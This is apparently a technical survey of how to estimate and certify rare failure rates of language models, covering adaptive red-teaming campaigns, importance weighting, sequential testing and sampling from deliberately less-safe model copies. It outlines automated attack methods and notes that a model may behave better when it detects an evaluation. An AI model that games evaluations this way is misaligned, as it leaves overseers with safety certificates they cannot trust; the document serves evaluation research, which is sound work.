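| Class of distributions | Full valuations | Yes-or-no answers at chosen prices |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone hazard rate | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Quasi-monotone hazard rate | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
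| Regular | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Quasi-regular | 1,000,000 | 4,600,000 |

A buyer's full valuation shows whether they would have accepted any given price, so a seller who has valuations can work out the result of every pricing experiment. Choosing each price based on earlier answers therefore cannot make yes-or-no answers more informative than valuations, and in three of the four classes the seller needs more yes-or-no answers than valuations.

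The seller in the right-hand column also gets one full valuation at the start. Without it, no finite number of pricing experiments is enough. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation*, give the example of exponentially distributed valuations with an unknown average. The seller cannot tell whether to start at a hundredth of a cent or at a million dollars, and no number of experiments is sure to reach the right range. One valuation gives the seller a rough idea of the scale. Their method then uses checks that need few experiments to discard prices that rarely produce a sale, since rare sales, like rare failures, take many trials to measure.

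Combining valuations with experiments does not always help. For the quasi-monotone class, 1,000 valuations reduce the number of experiments from 1,000,000 to 100,000. For the monotone and regular classes, a seller with a small fraction of the valuations in the table needs the same order of experiments as a seller with just one. Jin and colleagues prove that these limits hold even if the seller switches freely between valuations and experiments based on everything seen so far.

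In red-teaming, a pass-or-fail result at a chosen prompt resembles a pricing experiment, and a result that shows how close the model came to failing is more like a valuation. As with the earlier pricing results, the rates do not apply to red-teaming.

### What adaptive red-teaming finds

Adaptive red-teaming can find many more failures than a fixed set of prompts. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested an automated method in which one model, the Challenger, writes prompts, the target model answers and a third model judges the result. The method selects many of its risk categories by drawing a plausible failure rate for each one, based on the results so far, and testing the category with the highest draw. The draws for a category average 8% after ten tests with no failures and 50% after ten tests with five failures.

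In one experiment, seven models took turns as Challenger and judge, and the target was always Kimi K2.6. When the researchers sent the stored prompts unchanged, the judges found failures in 0% to 5.5% of cases. With adaptive prompts, the failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77% across the 49 Challenger-judge pairings. In tests of agents that use tools, the unchanged prompts revealed almost no failures, while the adaptive method revealed substantial numbers for every target.

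One run of 99 rounds shows how the method concentrates on weaknesses. It first tried 12 categories, one per round, and found no failures. The first failure came in round 13. Of the 87 prompts from round 13 on, 58 went to the two categories where the target was weakest.

Zhang and colleagues state that these results do not estimate how often failures occur in real use. They also count refusals of harmless requests and factual errors as failures, along with harmful output. To estimate a failure rate from such a search, the tester would at least need to know how likely the method was to choose each prompt, so that importance weights could correct for the choice.

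More rounds would not turn the share of failures into a failure rate either. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the average share over the seven judges had almost stopped changing, at 57.7% after 225 cases and 57.8% after 285, but individual judges' figures ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% for the same target. The choice of Challenger mattered even more. Averaged over judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found failures in 12.7% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 57.8%. Each pairing had only one run, so chance explains some of these differences, but the share of failures clearly depends on the Challenger and the judge as well as on the target.

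On 760 cases from harm benchmarks, explicit jailbreaks had one of the lowest failure rates of any category. This also gives some reason to doubt that the most blatant attacks are the hardest test.

### A whole campaign as one trial

If the share of successful prompts does not measure the failure rate, an adaptive campaign that finds no failures needs a different interpretation. Kaur proposes counting the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer. A second trial requires a different person or a new random seed, and it has to start from the beginning with no information from the first campaign.

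The result depends heavily on whether each campaign or each prompt counts as a trial. If thirty campaigns of 100 prompts find no failure, counting them as thirty trials gives an upper limit of 9.5%. Counting the prompts as 3,000 separate tests would make the limit look like about 0.1%. The 9.5% limit applies to the chance that such a campaign finds a failure, not to the failure rate in real use.

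How much a clean campaign proves depends on two probabilities. Let q1 be the chance that the campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q0 the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. A clean result from n separate campaigns is

((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))^n

times as likely from the acceptable model as from the unsafe one. The next table uses values that Kaur chose to illustrate the point, not measurements.

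| Test | q1 | q0 | How many times likelier a clean result is from the acceptable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 random prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| 4,400 random prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 9 |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |

One campaign that separates the two models well provides as much evidence as 4,400 random prompts, and more than five campaigns that succeed against almost every model. Kaur concludes that a high attack success rate does not make a red team's clean result convincing, because the same attacks may also succeed against acceptable models. Such a test also rejects acceptable models. If q0 is 85%, an acceptable model passes two campaigns only about 2% of the time.

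A certificate requires q1 to hold for every model above the tolerance. If every such model fails a campaign with probability at least 90%, requiring two clean campaigns keeps the probability of false certification to at most 1%. But Srivastava's hidden failures occur at a rate of one in 1,000, so a campaign of 100 prompts finds them only 9.5% of the time, and a model with those failures would pass both campaigns 82% of the time.

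Testers can measure q1 by running campaigns against a model they know is unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against them. Even if ten separate campaigns all succeed against the reference model, the 95% lower limit on q1 is only 74%. At that value, the tester needs three clean campaigns, not two, to keep the false certification probability below 5%. The result applies only to models at least as easy to break as the reference model. If the model under test behaves better when it detects an evaluation, the measured q1 will be too high.

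Kaur thinks the most important open question about these limits is whether adaptive testing for rare harms can avoid a number of tests that grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure rate. Srivastava's construction shows that no method can avoid this growth for every possible model. The severity example shows that when the tester has a reliable scale, one test is enough at any tolerance, so the growth disappears. Which of these cases real models resemble more closely is an empirical question.

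Kaur suggests one reason to expect little improvement, though not as a proof. If a model infers that it is being tested and uses a single strategy for the whole evaluation, all its answers depend on that strategy, so together they cannot reveal more about the model's safety than the strategy itself does.

Researchers could study the question by training models to fail at known rates, such as one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and counting the prompts red teams need to find a failure. If that number grew much less than tenfold at each step, adaptive testing would scale better than 1/p, at least for the kinds of failure the researchers planted.

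## Turning red-team results into a valid upper bound

A red team's results can give a valid upper bound on the failure rate if the tester knows how likely the team was to choose each prompt, and if every failing prompt had some chance of being chosen. Human red-teamers meet neither condition. A tester can still certify a model by drawing some of the tests at random from real use and letting the red team choose the rest. If half the tests are random draws, certifying a rate of one in 1,000 takes 5,990 tests, twice as many as with random draws alone.

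### Success rates and failure rates

Suppose a model fails on 30% of role-plays in which a chemist teaches an apprentice, and never fails on anything else. A red team that has found this weakness sends 1,000 such prompts and gets about 300 failures. If one real use in 30,000 is such a role-play, the deployment failure rate is 0.3/30,000, or one in 100,000.

A second model refuses all 1,000 of the team's attacks, which are in English. But it fails on 2% of requests in a language that nobody on the team speaks, and that language makes up 5% of real use. Its overall failure rate is therefore one in 1,000, a hundred times that of the first model.

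Kaur points out that a clean run on one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another. All the failures could lie in a region that real use almost always reaches but the tests almost never do.

### Weighting the results

A tester who knows the selection probabilities can correct for them by weighting each failure. The importance weight is the prompt's probability in real use divided by its probability under the test procedure. The tester adds up the weights of all the failures and divides by the total number of tests.

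If a model fails on 1% of role-play requests, which make up 5% of real use, and on 0.01% of all other requests, its deployment failure rate is 0.0595%. The table shows what a tester would find on average by sending different shares of role-play requests.

| Share of tests on role-play | Weight of a role-play failure | Weight of any other failure | Share of tests that fail | Weighted average | Tests needed for the same precision |
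|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in real use | 1 | 1 | 0.0595% | 0.0595% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.505% | 0.0595% | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.056 | 9.5 | 0.901% | 0.0595% | 1.56 |

The weighted average stays correct even if the red team changes the shares as it goes. Let d(x) be the probability of prompt x in real use and f(x) the model's failure rate on it. Let r_t(x) be the probability that the team picks x for test t, given everything it has seen so far. The average weighted result of test t, given that history, is

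Σ_x r_t(x) · ( d(x) / r_t(x) ) · f(x) = Σ_x d(x) f(x) = p.

Because the team's probabilities cancel, the team can move from 5% role-play to 90% after its first success, as long as it sets the probabilities for each test before seeing that test's result. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) gives this argument for comparisons between two systems. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds confidence bounds from weighted results of this kind.

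The last column of the table, which follows from Hait's variance formula, shows that concentrating tests on a weak spot helps only up to a point. With 90% of tests on role-play, each of the few failures found elsewhere counts as 9.5, and the number found varies by chance. Hait calls sampling directly from real use "a strong default" for a tester with one fixed target. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that choosing benchmark questions uniformly at random sometimes beat rules that adapted to earlier answers.

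The cancellation also requires r_t(x) to be above zero for every prompt that real users send and the model fails on. A team that sent only role-play requests would get a weighted average of 0.05%, and running more of these tests would never reveal the failures on other prompts. If none of the failures came from role-play requests, the average would be zero.

Human red-teamers can't supply the probabilities. They don't know how likely they were to write a given prompt, and nobody knows how often real users would send exactly that prompt. Among automated attacks, Waudby-Smith and colleagues exclude algorithms that always take the highest-scoring option, because every other option then has zero probability. They allow methods that choose at random, although the probabilities can be hard to compute. CART, for example, draws many of its risk categories at random, but a language model then writes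 the prompt, so the tester would also need the probability of each prompt within its category.

A red team could solve this by setting the probability of testing each category instead of choosing the prompts. A computer would then draw a category and a real request from within it. The tester would need to know only each category's share of real use. But the team would no longer write prompts that nobody had thought of, which is much of the reason for having a red team.

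*CELEUS* (2026) applies such weights to a fixed pool of test items. It favours items that look informative, keeps every item's selection probability above a floor and weights the results accordingly. It reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer judged items than the comparison methods. This saves only judging, because the model under test still has to answer every item in the pool.

The pool is also only a sample of real use, so *CELEUS* splits alpha in two, with one part for selection from the pool and the other for the difference between the pool and the population it was drawn from. If each part gets 2.5%, the pool must contain about 2.2 million items under the paper's formula to bring the margin for that difference down to 0.001. That margin alone would use up a tolerance of one in 1,000.

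### Reserving some tests for random draws

Suppose the tester draws a fraction λ of the tests from the deployment distribution and lets the red team choose the rest freely. The chance that a test picks a given prompt is then at least λ times that prompt's probability in deployment, so no importance weight exceeds 1/λ. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) describes this safeguard, known as defensive importance sampling.

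The limit on the weights holds even if nobody knows the red team's probabilities, and it is enough to give a valid upper bound when no test fails. If the failure rate is above p0, each test fails with probability at least λp0, so the chance of n clean tests is less than (1 − λp0)^n. With λ = 0.5 and p0 = 0.001, this bound falls to 5% at 5,990 tests.

No analysis of the same design can do much better. The hardest bad model to catch fails only on prompts that the red team would never try, such as those in a language none of its members speak. Only the random half of the tests can expose that model, so the two-model proof applies to that half alone. Red-team prompts catch Srivastava's scattered triggers as well as random draws do, but a certificate has to cover both kinds of failure.

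| Fraction drawn from real use, λ | Random draws | Prompts chosen by the red team | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 0 | 2,995 |
| 0.9 | 2,995 | 333 | 3,328 |
| 0.5 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.1 | 2,995 | 26,955 | 29,950 |

The red team's prompts don't reduce the number of random draws needed to certify a model, but they can expose a bad model sooner. If a model fails on 2% of role-play requests and on no others, and role-play makes up 5% of real use, its overall failure rate is one in 1,000. A team that suspects role-play and tests only those requests has a 95% chance of finding a failure within 150 prompts, while random sampling from real use needs 2,995 prompts for the same chance.

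The tester has to decide in advance how a red-team success affects the certificate. Refusing to certify any model that fails in either the random draws or the red-team search keeps alpha at 5%, because counting the search can only lead to more refusals. But this rule would also refuse the model that fails on chemistry role-plays, whose failure rate is one in 100,000. If only the random draws count towards the certificate, that model passes 97% of the time, and the developer can use the red team's findings to repair it.

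Engineers use the same safeguard when estimating the probability of rare events. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 on one problem, with 20 runs for each value, and no run returned an estimate of zero. On two other problems, with true rates of about one in 4,300 and one in 17,000, one of the methods it compared returned exactly zero because none of its samples landed on a failure.

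### Stopping early and testing for longer

The tests so far have a fixed sample size, but testers usually look at results as they arrive. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe the common case in which a result is inconclusive and the tester collects more data. The sample size then depends on the data, so an ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee.

Allowing one extension after a failure, as in the earlier example of a 2,995-test run, raises the probability of false certification from 5% to 7.6%. Allowing a second raises it to 9.4%, and a third to 10.8%. With no limit on extensions, a model just above the tolerance is almost certain to pass eventually.

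Anytime-valid methods let the tester stop whenever they like. In the simplest one, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each test that the model's failure rate is some lower value p1 instead of the tolerance p0. A clean test multiplies the stake by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), and a failure multiplies it by p1/p0. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under p1 divided by its probability under p0. The tester certifies the model if the stake ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%.

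If the true failure rate is exactly p0, the average factor is

(1 − p0) · (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) + p0 · p1/p0 = (1 − p1) + p1 = 1,

so the bet is fair. Statisticians call such a stake a test martingale. If the true rate is above p0, failures are more frequent and the stake shrinks on average. In neither case can the average stake exceed 1, whenever the tester stops. A stake that reached 20 with a probability above 5% would average more than 1, so a bad model gets the certificate at most 5% of the time.

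This last step is Ville's inequality (1939). *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) states it for any product of non-negative factors that each average at most 1 given the past. The factors therefore need not be independent, and the tester may choose each bet based on earlier results. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) argues that every anytime-valid method that cannot be improved on must use stakes of this kind.

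The choice of p1 determines how the test treats failures. The table is for a tolerance of one in 1,000 and an alpha of 5%.

| Failure rate the tester bets on, p1 | Clean tests needed | Extra tests after each failure | Average tests if the model's rate is p1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | No certificate possible | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,327 | 2,558 | 4,470 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,987 | 1,386 | 19,500 |

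In the first row, the tester bets on a flawless model. Each clean test multiplies the stake by 1/0.999, which brings it to 20 after 2,995 tests, the same number the zero-failure test needs. Continuous monitoring therefore requires no extra tests. Only an unbroken run of 2,995 clean tests leads to a certificate, so checking the results early gives the tester no additional chance to certify a bad model.

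Betting on a rate of one in 2,000 takes more clean tests but allows for failures. Testing a model with that rate takes 19,500 tests on average, compared with about 31,400 when the number is fixed in advance and the tester accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the model. Some runs take much longer, and testing a bad model may never produce a result, so the tester also needs to limit the total.

A tester who doesn't know which failure rate to bet on can split the stake between two. If half is bet on a flawless model and half on a failure rate of one in 2,000, certification takes about 3,530 clean tests. A failure wipes out the bet on a flawless model but only halves the bet on one in 2,000.

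The same bets can produce a running upper bound. The tester bets against every possible failure rate at once and discards each rate whose stake reaches 20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 95%, all contain the true rate. If every bet is on a flawless model, the upper bound after n clean tests is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same as for a run of fixed length. If the first failure then comes at test 2,001, the bound of one in 668 from the 2,000 clean tests remains valid, but further tests cannot lower it.

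Some anytime-valid bounds are far less efficient for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality to decide when a model's violation rate on a prompt is low enough. Even with no violations, its formula requires about 3.4 million samples to show that the rate is at most one in 1,000, more than twice the 1.5 million that Hoeffding's inequality requires when the sample size is fixed in advance. Importance weights also slow anytime-valid methods down. Hsu and Shekhar show that a question with a very small selection probability, and so a very large weight, forces the tester to make small bets throughout.

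Anytime validity does not make a red team's prompts a sample of real use. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) bounds the average of each observation's expected value, given the observations before it. For a red team that uses no weights, this is the average failure rate on the prompts it asked. After 2,995 clean adaptive prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that the model would fail on those prompts at most once in 1,000 replies on average. The model with the unsafe language could pass such a test in English every time, and the bound would be correct for the English prompts. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the clean run shows only that it passed those 2,995.

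### Fixing the model and testing again

When a model fails the test, the developer usually repairs it and tests again, and each new version gets another chance to pass by luck. Suppose ten versions in a row have failure rates just above the tolerance, and each gets an independent zero-failure test with an alpha of 5%. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If all ten have twice the tolerated failure rate, that chance falls to 2.5%. The same calculation applies to a developer who trains ten variants and releases one that passes.

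Reusing the same prompts makes the problem much worse. A model that fails once in 500 uses, with its failures spread across many unrelated prompts, fails about six times in 2,995 tests. If the developer trains the model to refuse those prompts and repeats the same test, the model may well pass, even though its failure rate has hardly changed. With a fresh sample of 2,995 prompts, it would pass only 0.25% of the time.

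The developer therefore needs fresh random draws for each version and a limit on the total chance of error across all rounds. With ten rounds, the Bonferroni correction gives each round an alpha of 0.5%, which requires 5,296 clean tests per round instead of 2,995. The total chance of false certification is then at most 5%, even if repairs depend on earlier results.

A developer who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can set the allowance at 2.5% for the first round and halve it for each later round, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first round takes 3,688 clean tests, each later round takes about 693 more than the one before, and the tenth takes 9,923.

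Unsuccessful rounds are often much shorter, because a zero-failure test can stop at the first failure. If a version fails once in 100 uses, the first failure appears after about 100 tests on average. Clean results from an earlier version don't count towards the next version's total, because a repair can cause new failures.

### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software engineers have measured how far adaptive testing can distort a risk estimate. In fuzzing, a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A blackbox fuzzer draws every input from the same distribution, as in passive sampling. A greybox fuzzer adapts by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the code and altering these inputs, called seeds, to make new ones.

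If a campaign has found no bugs, its residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers one. *STADS* (2018) estimates this with methods that ecologists use to count undiscovered species, treating each piece of code as a species. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of pieces that exactly one input has reached by the total number of inputs. With five such pieces and 10,000 inputs, the estimate is one in 2,000. The estimate can be above zero even though no bug has appeared, because the tester also records which code each input reaches.

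For blackbox fuzzing, this estimate is usually too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain that it estimates the expected number of new pieces of code the next input will reach, which is at least as large as the chance of reaching any. In their hypothetical example, one input follows a long path and raises the number of pieces reached only once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece no other input reached, so their estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03.

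They tested both estimators on four programs with known bugs. The Good–Turing estimator's average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the true residual risk, and their own estimator's was between 39 and 348 times. Overestimates like these waste testing time, but they don't make a program look safer than it is.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that blackbox estimators substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. As the fuzzer collects better seeds, its chance of finding a particular error rises, but the estimators assume it stays the same. The paper calls this adaptive bias. An engineer who trusted such an estimate might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the intended level.

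Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. Lee and Böhme later tested both, along with an improved version of the second. They ran a 24-hour greybox campaign 20 times on each of eight programs and compared each estimate with the share of later inputs that reached new code.

| Estimator | Method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Counts only code reached since the last new seed | 2,600 times too low |
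| Mean Local | Makes an estimate for each seed and averages them by how often the fuzzer picks each seed | 70 times too high |
| Lee and Böhme's version | As Mean Local, but counts code that the same single input reached only once | 33 times too high |

The Reset estimator was at least 100 times too low on every program. Mean Local makes the safer error of estimating too high, partly because it gives a high default value to seeds the fuzzer has not yet used.

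*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggested looking to ecology for a correction. When ecologists search more intensively wherever they have found a species, they use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by the inverse of its selection probability. *CELEUS* uses the same type of weight, and applying it to a fuzzer would also require knowing the fuzzer's selection probabilities.

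Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would apply to the fuzzer's next input rather than the next user's. Red-teamers would also need a substitute for code coverage, because a single prompt runs nearly all of a language model's code. They could group similar replies and treat each group as a species, but the estimate would then depend on how they grouped the replies.

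## Ways to use fewer samples and what each one assumes

Researchers have used about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability of outputs that occur less than once in ten million attempts, where plain sampling takes about 92 million. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, which apply to testers who see only a model's outputs and know nothing about how it fails. Testers can use fewer samples if they can alter the model, read its internal state, or rely on assumptions about rare failures. But if those assumptions are wrong, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise, so none of these methods certifies a failure rate unless the tester can justify the assumption behind it.

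### One prompt or all prompts

Some of these methods measure the chance that one fixed prompt leads to harm. The failure rate is the average of that chance over the prompts seen in real use. Even if a method needs few samples to measure the chance for each prompt, certifying the average may still take many.

Suppose a perfect method gives the exact chance of harm for any prompt, and the tolerance is one in 1,000. If every prompt fails once in 1,000 replies, testing a single prompt reveals the failure rate. If one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do, the tester still needs 2,995 random prompts, as many as with a single ordinary reply to each. The saving depends on the highest chance of harm that any prompt can have:

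| Highest chance of harm on any prompt | Random prompts needed, even with exact chances |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 |
| 10% | 299 |
| 1% | 29 |

With a limit of 1%, 2,995 single replies would also be enough, so the perfect method saves replies only if it uses fewer than about 100 per prompt.

Such a limit does not hold for real models. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without attempting a jailbreak. For one request, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%. In a subset of 100 requests, sampling 100 replies to each original wording turned up at least one harmful reply for 11% of the requests. With the worst rewording of each request, the share was 61%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users phrase the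 same request differently.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

For a fixed prompt, a tester can sample replies from a less safe copy of the model and use importance weights to correct for the change. The tester can calculate each reply's weight from the probabilities the two models assign to its words.

Angell and colleagues make the copy by shifting the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They then bring it closer to the original by either mixing the two models' probabilities for each word or having the copy write the opening of a reply and the original write the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests and keep them for all the others.

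On five open models, this method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It needed only 500 replies to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison used 10,000 plain replies per request and left out every request for which none of them was harmful, so it is a weak check on the lowest probabilities it covers. If the true chance is one in 10,000, plain sampling finds no harmful reply 37% of the time, and for the requests that remain, it overestimates the chance by 58% on average. Some of the paper's estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion for Phi-4, and plain sampling can't check them.

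Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the copy instead. Training rewards it for moving towards the rare event and penalises it for departing from the original model's word probabilities. The penalty increases if a few replies start to dominate the weights. After training, the tester draws new samples from the copy and weights them as before. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this one needs no examples of the rare event, but it needs a signal that shows when the copy is getting closer to it.

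Yang and colleagues mostly estimated how often a small model would write a particular ordinary word, so that they would have reliable answers to compare with. They could calculate those answers from the model's next-word probabilities, even for words that never appeared in a sample. The paper covers 319 events on two models, with probabilities down to one in a billion. The table shows how many samples were needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The figures are for GPT-2 Small, and the last column also counts the training of the copy.

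| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from the copy | Saving in total computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word appears | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three words appear in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words appear in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three commoner words appear in any order | 1 in 2,000 | 5,927 | 384 | None: 11 times the cost |

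The savings shrink when an event can happen in several ways, because the copy has to produce all of them in roughly the right proportions. Harmful replies can take many forms, and they lack the exact training signal that a single word provides, so the savings for single words may be a poor guide to the savings for harmful replies.

### How many samples the copy needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general law. The number of samples needed is roughly

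n ≈ exp( KL(P‖Q) ),

where Q is the distribution that the tester samples from and P is the one of interest. For a rare event, P is the original model's distribution restricted to replies in which the event happens.

In plain sampling, Q is the original model. Each harmful reply is then 1/p times as likely under P as under Q, where p is the chance of a harmful reply to this prompt. The KL divergence is ln(1/p), so the law gives n ≈ 1/p, the usual number of samples.

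For a less safe copy that gives harmful replies with probability r, the divergence has two parts. One is ln(1/r), and the other is the KL divergence between the two models' harmful replies, which measures how much they differ in kind. The law becomes

n ≈ (1/r) × exp( difference between the harmful replies ).

Making the copy less safe increases r, but it also tends to change which harmful replies it gives.

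Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 replies. Half of those harmful replies comply at once, and the other half begin with a refusal and then comply. Sampling from a copy that gives harmful replies 10% of the time, in the same proportions, greatly reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the original model's rate. But a copy altered to refuse less may hardly ever begin with a refusal. In the last row of the table, only one in 10,000 of the copy's harmful replies begins that way.

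| Where the samples come from | exp(KL) | Samples must far exceed | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A copy with the right mix of harmful replies | 10 | 10 | 900 |
| A copy that rarely refuses first | 500 | 50,000 | 2,500,000 |

The third column comes from *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the approximate law with an exact condition. Each harmful reply from the original model has a ratio, which is its probability under P divided by its probability under the copy. The estimate converges only if the number of samples becomes much larger than this ratio for almost all such replies. For the copy that rarely refuses first, the ratio is 5 for half of the original's harmful replies and 50,000 for the other half. The law averages the logarithms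 of these ratios, which is equivalent to a single ratio of 500, so it doesn't show how hard the second half is to find.

The last column, which uses Yang and colleagues' formula for the variance, shows that a badly chosen copy can need more samples than the original model. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the variance often overstates the number of samples needed for a usable estimate, because a few improbable samples can dominate the variance. In one of their examples, with 100 coin tosses in each sample, the sample size based on the variance is about 2.8 million, while exp(KL) is about 3,700.

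In a simple enough problem, importance sampling can remove the dependence on p. Beh and colleagues study the chance that a high-dimensional Gaussian variable exceeds a high threshold in one direction. With the best Gaussian proposal, exp(KL) approaches about 1.5 as the event becomes rarer. But if the proposal's direction is slightly wrong and the error doesn't shrink as the event becomes rarer, the KL divergence grows without limit. It is not known whether the result extends to other kinds of rare event.

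### Why a precise estimate is not a certificate

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 replies from the copy that rarely refuses first. There is a 99% chance that none of the harmful ones begins with a refusal. In that case, the tester sees about 100 harmful replies with nearly equal weights and estimates the chance of harm at one in 20,000, with an apparent standard error of about 10%. The true chance is twice as high. If replies that refuse first made up 99% of the original's harmful replies, the estimate would be 100 times too low and look just as precise.

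Checking the weights doesn't reveal that replies are missing. The weights should average 1 over all replies, including harmless ones, but in this example the missing replies lower the average by 0.00005, far too little to notice. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a test based on the estimated variance will, with high probability, indicate success by a sample size that doesn't depend on the estimation problem. That sample size is enormous, so the proof is an objection in principle, but they also show the test failing in practice on the coin-toss example.

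They suggest checking the largest single weight's share of the total, and then give a case in which that check also fails. Suppose a tester samples a million possible outcomes with equal probability, but one of them actually occurs about half the time. After 1,000 samples, the tester has almost certainly missed that outcome. All the weights seen so far are equal, so the largest is only 0.1% of the total.

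Yang and colleagues likewise say that the weights they observe during training don't guarantee that the copy covers every way the event can happen. Their penalty keeps the copy from concentrating on a few of the replies it has found, but it can't recover a kind of reply that the training signal misses.

A better check on the copy's samples would not solve this, by the two-model argument. The samples look nearly the same whether the original model is harmless on a prompt or gives harmful replies of a kind that the copy almost never writes. To tell the two cases apart, the tester must draw as many complete replies from the original as plain sampling would need.

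Mixing the models word by word, as Angell and colleagues do, gives a much weaker safeguard than reserving a share of complete replies for the original model. If the original contributes half of each word's probability, no word can have a weight above 2. But a reply's weight is the product of its words' weights, so the limit is about 1,000 after ten words and about 10^30 after 100. Letting the original finish the reply helps, because each word it writes alone has a weight of 1.

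A tester could get a valid certificate from fewer samples by assuming that the copy is at least ten times as likely as the original to write each harmful reply. Each harmful reply would then have a weight of at most 0.1, and the tester would need roughly a tenth as many samples. The tester can check this assumption for harmful replies the copy has written, but not for those it hasn't written.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

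Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The tester estimates the share of cases that pass each stage, among those that reach it, and multiplies the shares together. If 40% pass each stage, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this to a problem from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025). The problem is to estimate how often a model that always writes its most likely next word will write a particular rare word, when each input is a string of independently drawn words. This is a rate across inputs rather than the chance of harm on one prompt, though the inputs are not real requests.

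The method works on activations, the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a word:

1. Collect activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs and fit a probability distribution to them. Start with 2,000 of the activations.
2. Score each one by how far the rare word is from being the model's first choice. Keep the best 40% and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move the copies around at random, in proportion to the fitted distribution, and reject any move that falls below the current threshold.
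4. Repeat with a higher threshold until the rare word wins. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage.

The number of stages grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. A word with a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 13 stages, and one with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23. Each stage makes 900 moves for each of the 2,000 activations, so 23 stages take about 41 million moves, but each move requires only the last step of the model's calculation. If the activations at each stage were independent, the standard error for the rarest words would be about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 60 billion inputs for the same precision.

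The actual errors were much larger. Parulekar and Liu tested the method on three small models with one to four layers, using eight kinds of input and 256 rare words. The spread of errors across words ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for the methods they compared. Repeated runs on the same word differed far less, so most of the error is not due to random sampling. Part of it comes from noise in the reference values, since 4.3 billion random inputs produce only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion word, but this noise is too small to explain the spread.

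The main cause of the worst underestimates was the fitted distribution. Splitting estimates how often the rare word would win if activations followed that distribution, which was fitted to 65,536 inputs but has to describe one-in-a-billion events. A sample of that size has at least a 95% chance of including any given kind of input that occurs more than about once in 22,000 times. It may include none of the rarer kinds, and adding stages or moves would not reveal them. Splitting can also reach activations that no real input produces.

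Wu and Hilton's methods make different errors. Their importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare word, and for the rarest words it often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Their other method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 inputs would give 4.3 billion combinations. It assumes the two parts are independent, which they are not, and its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest words.

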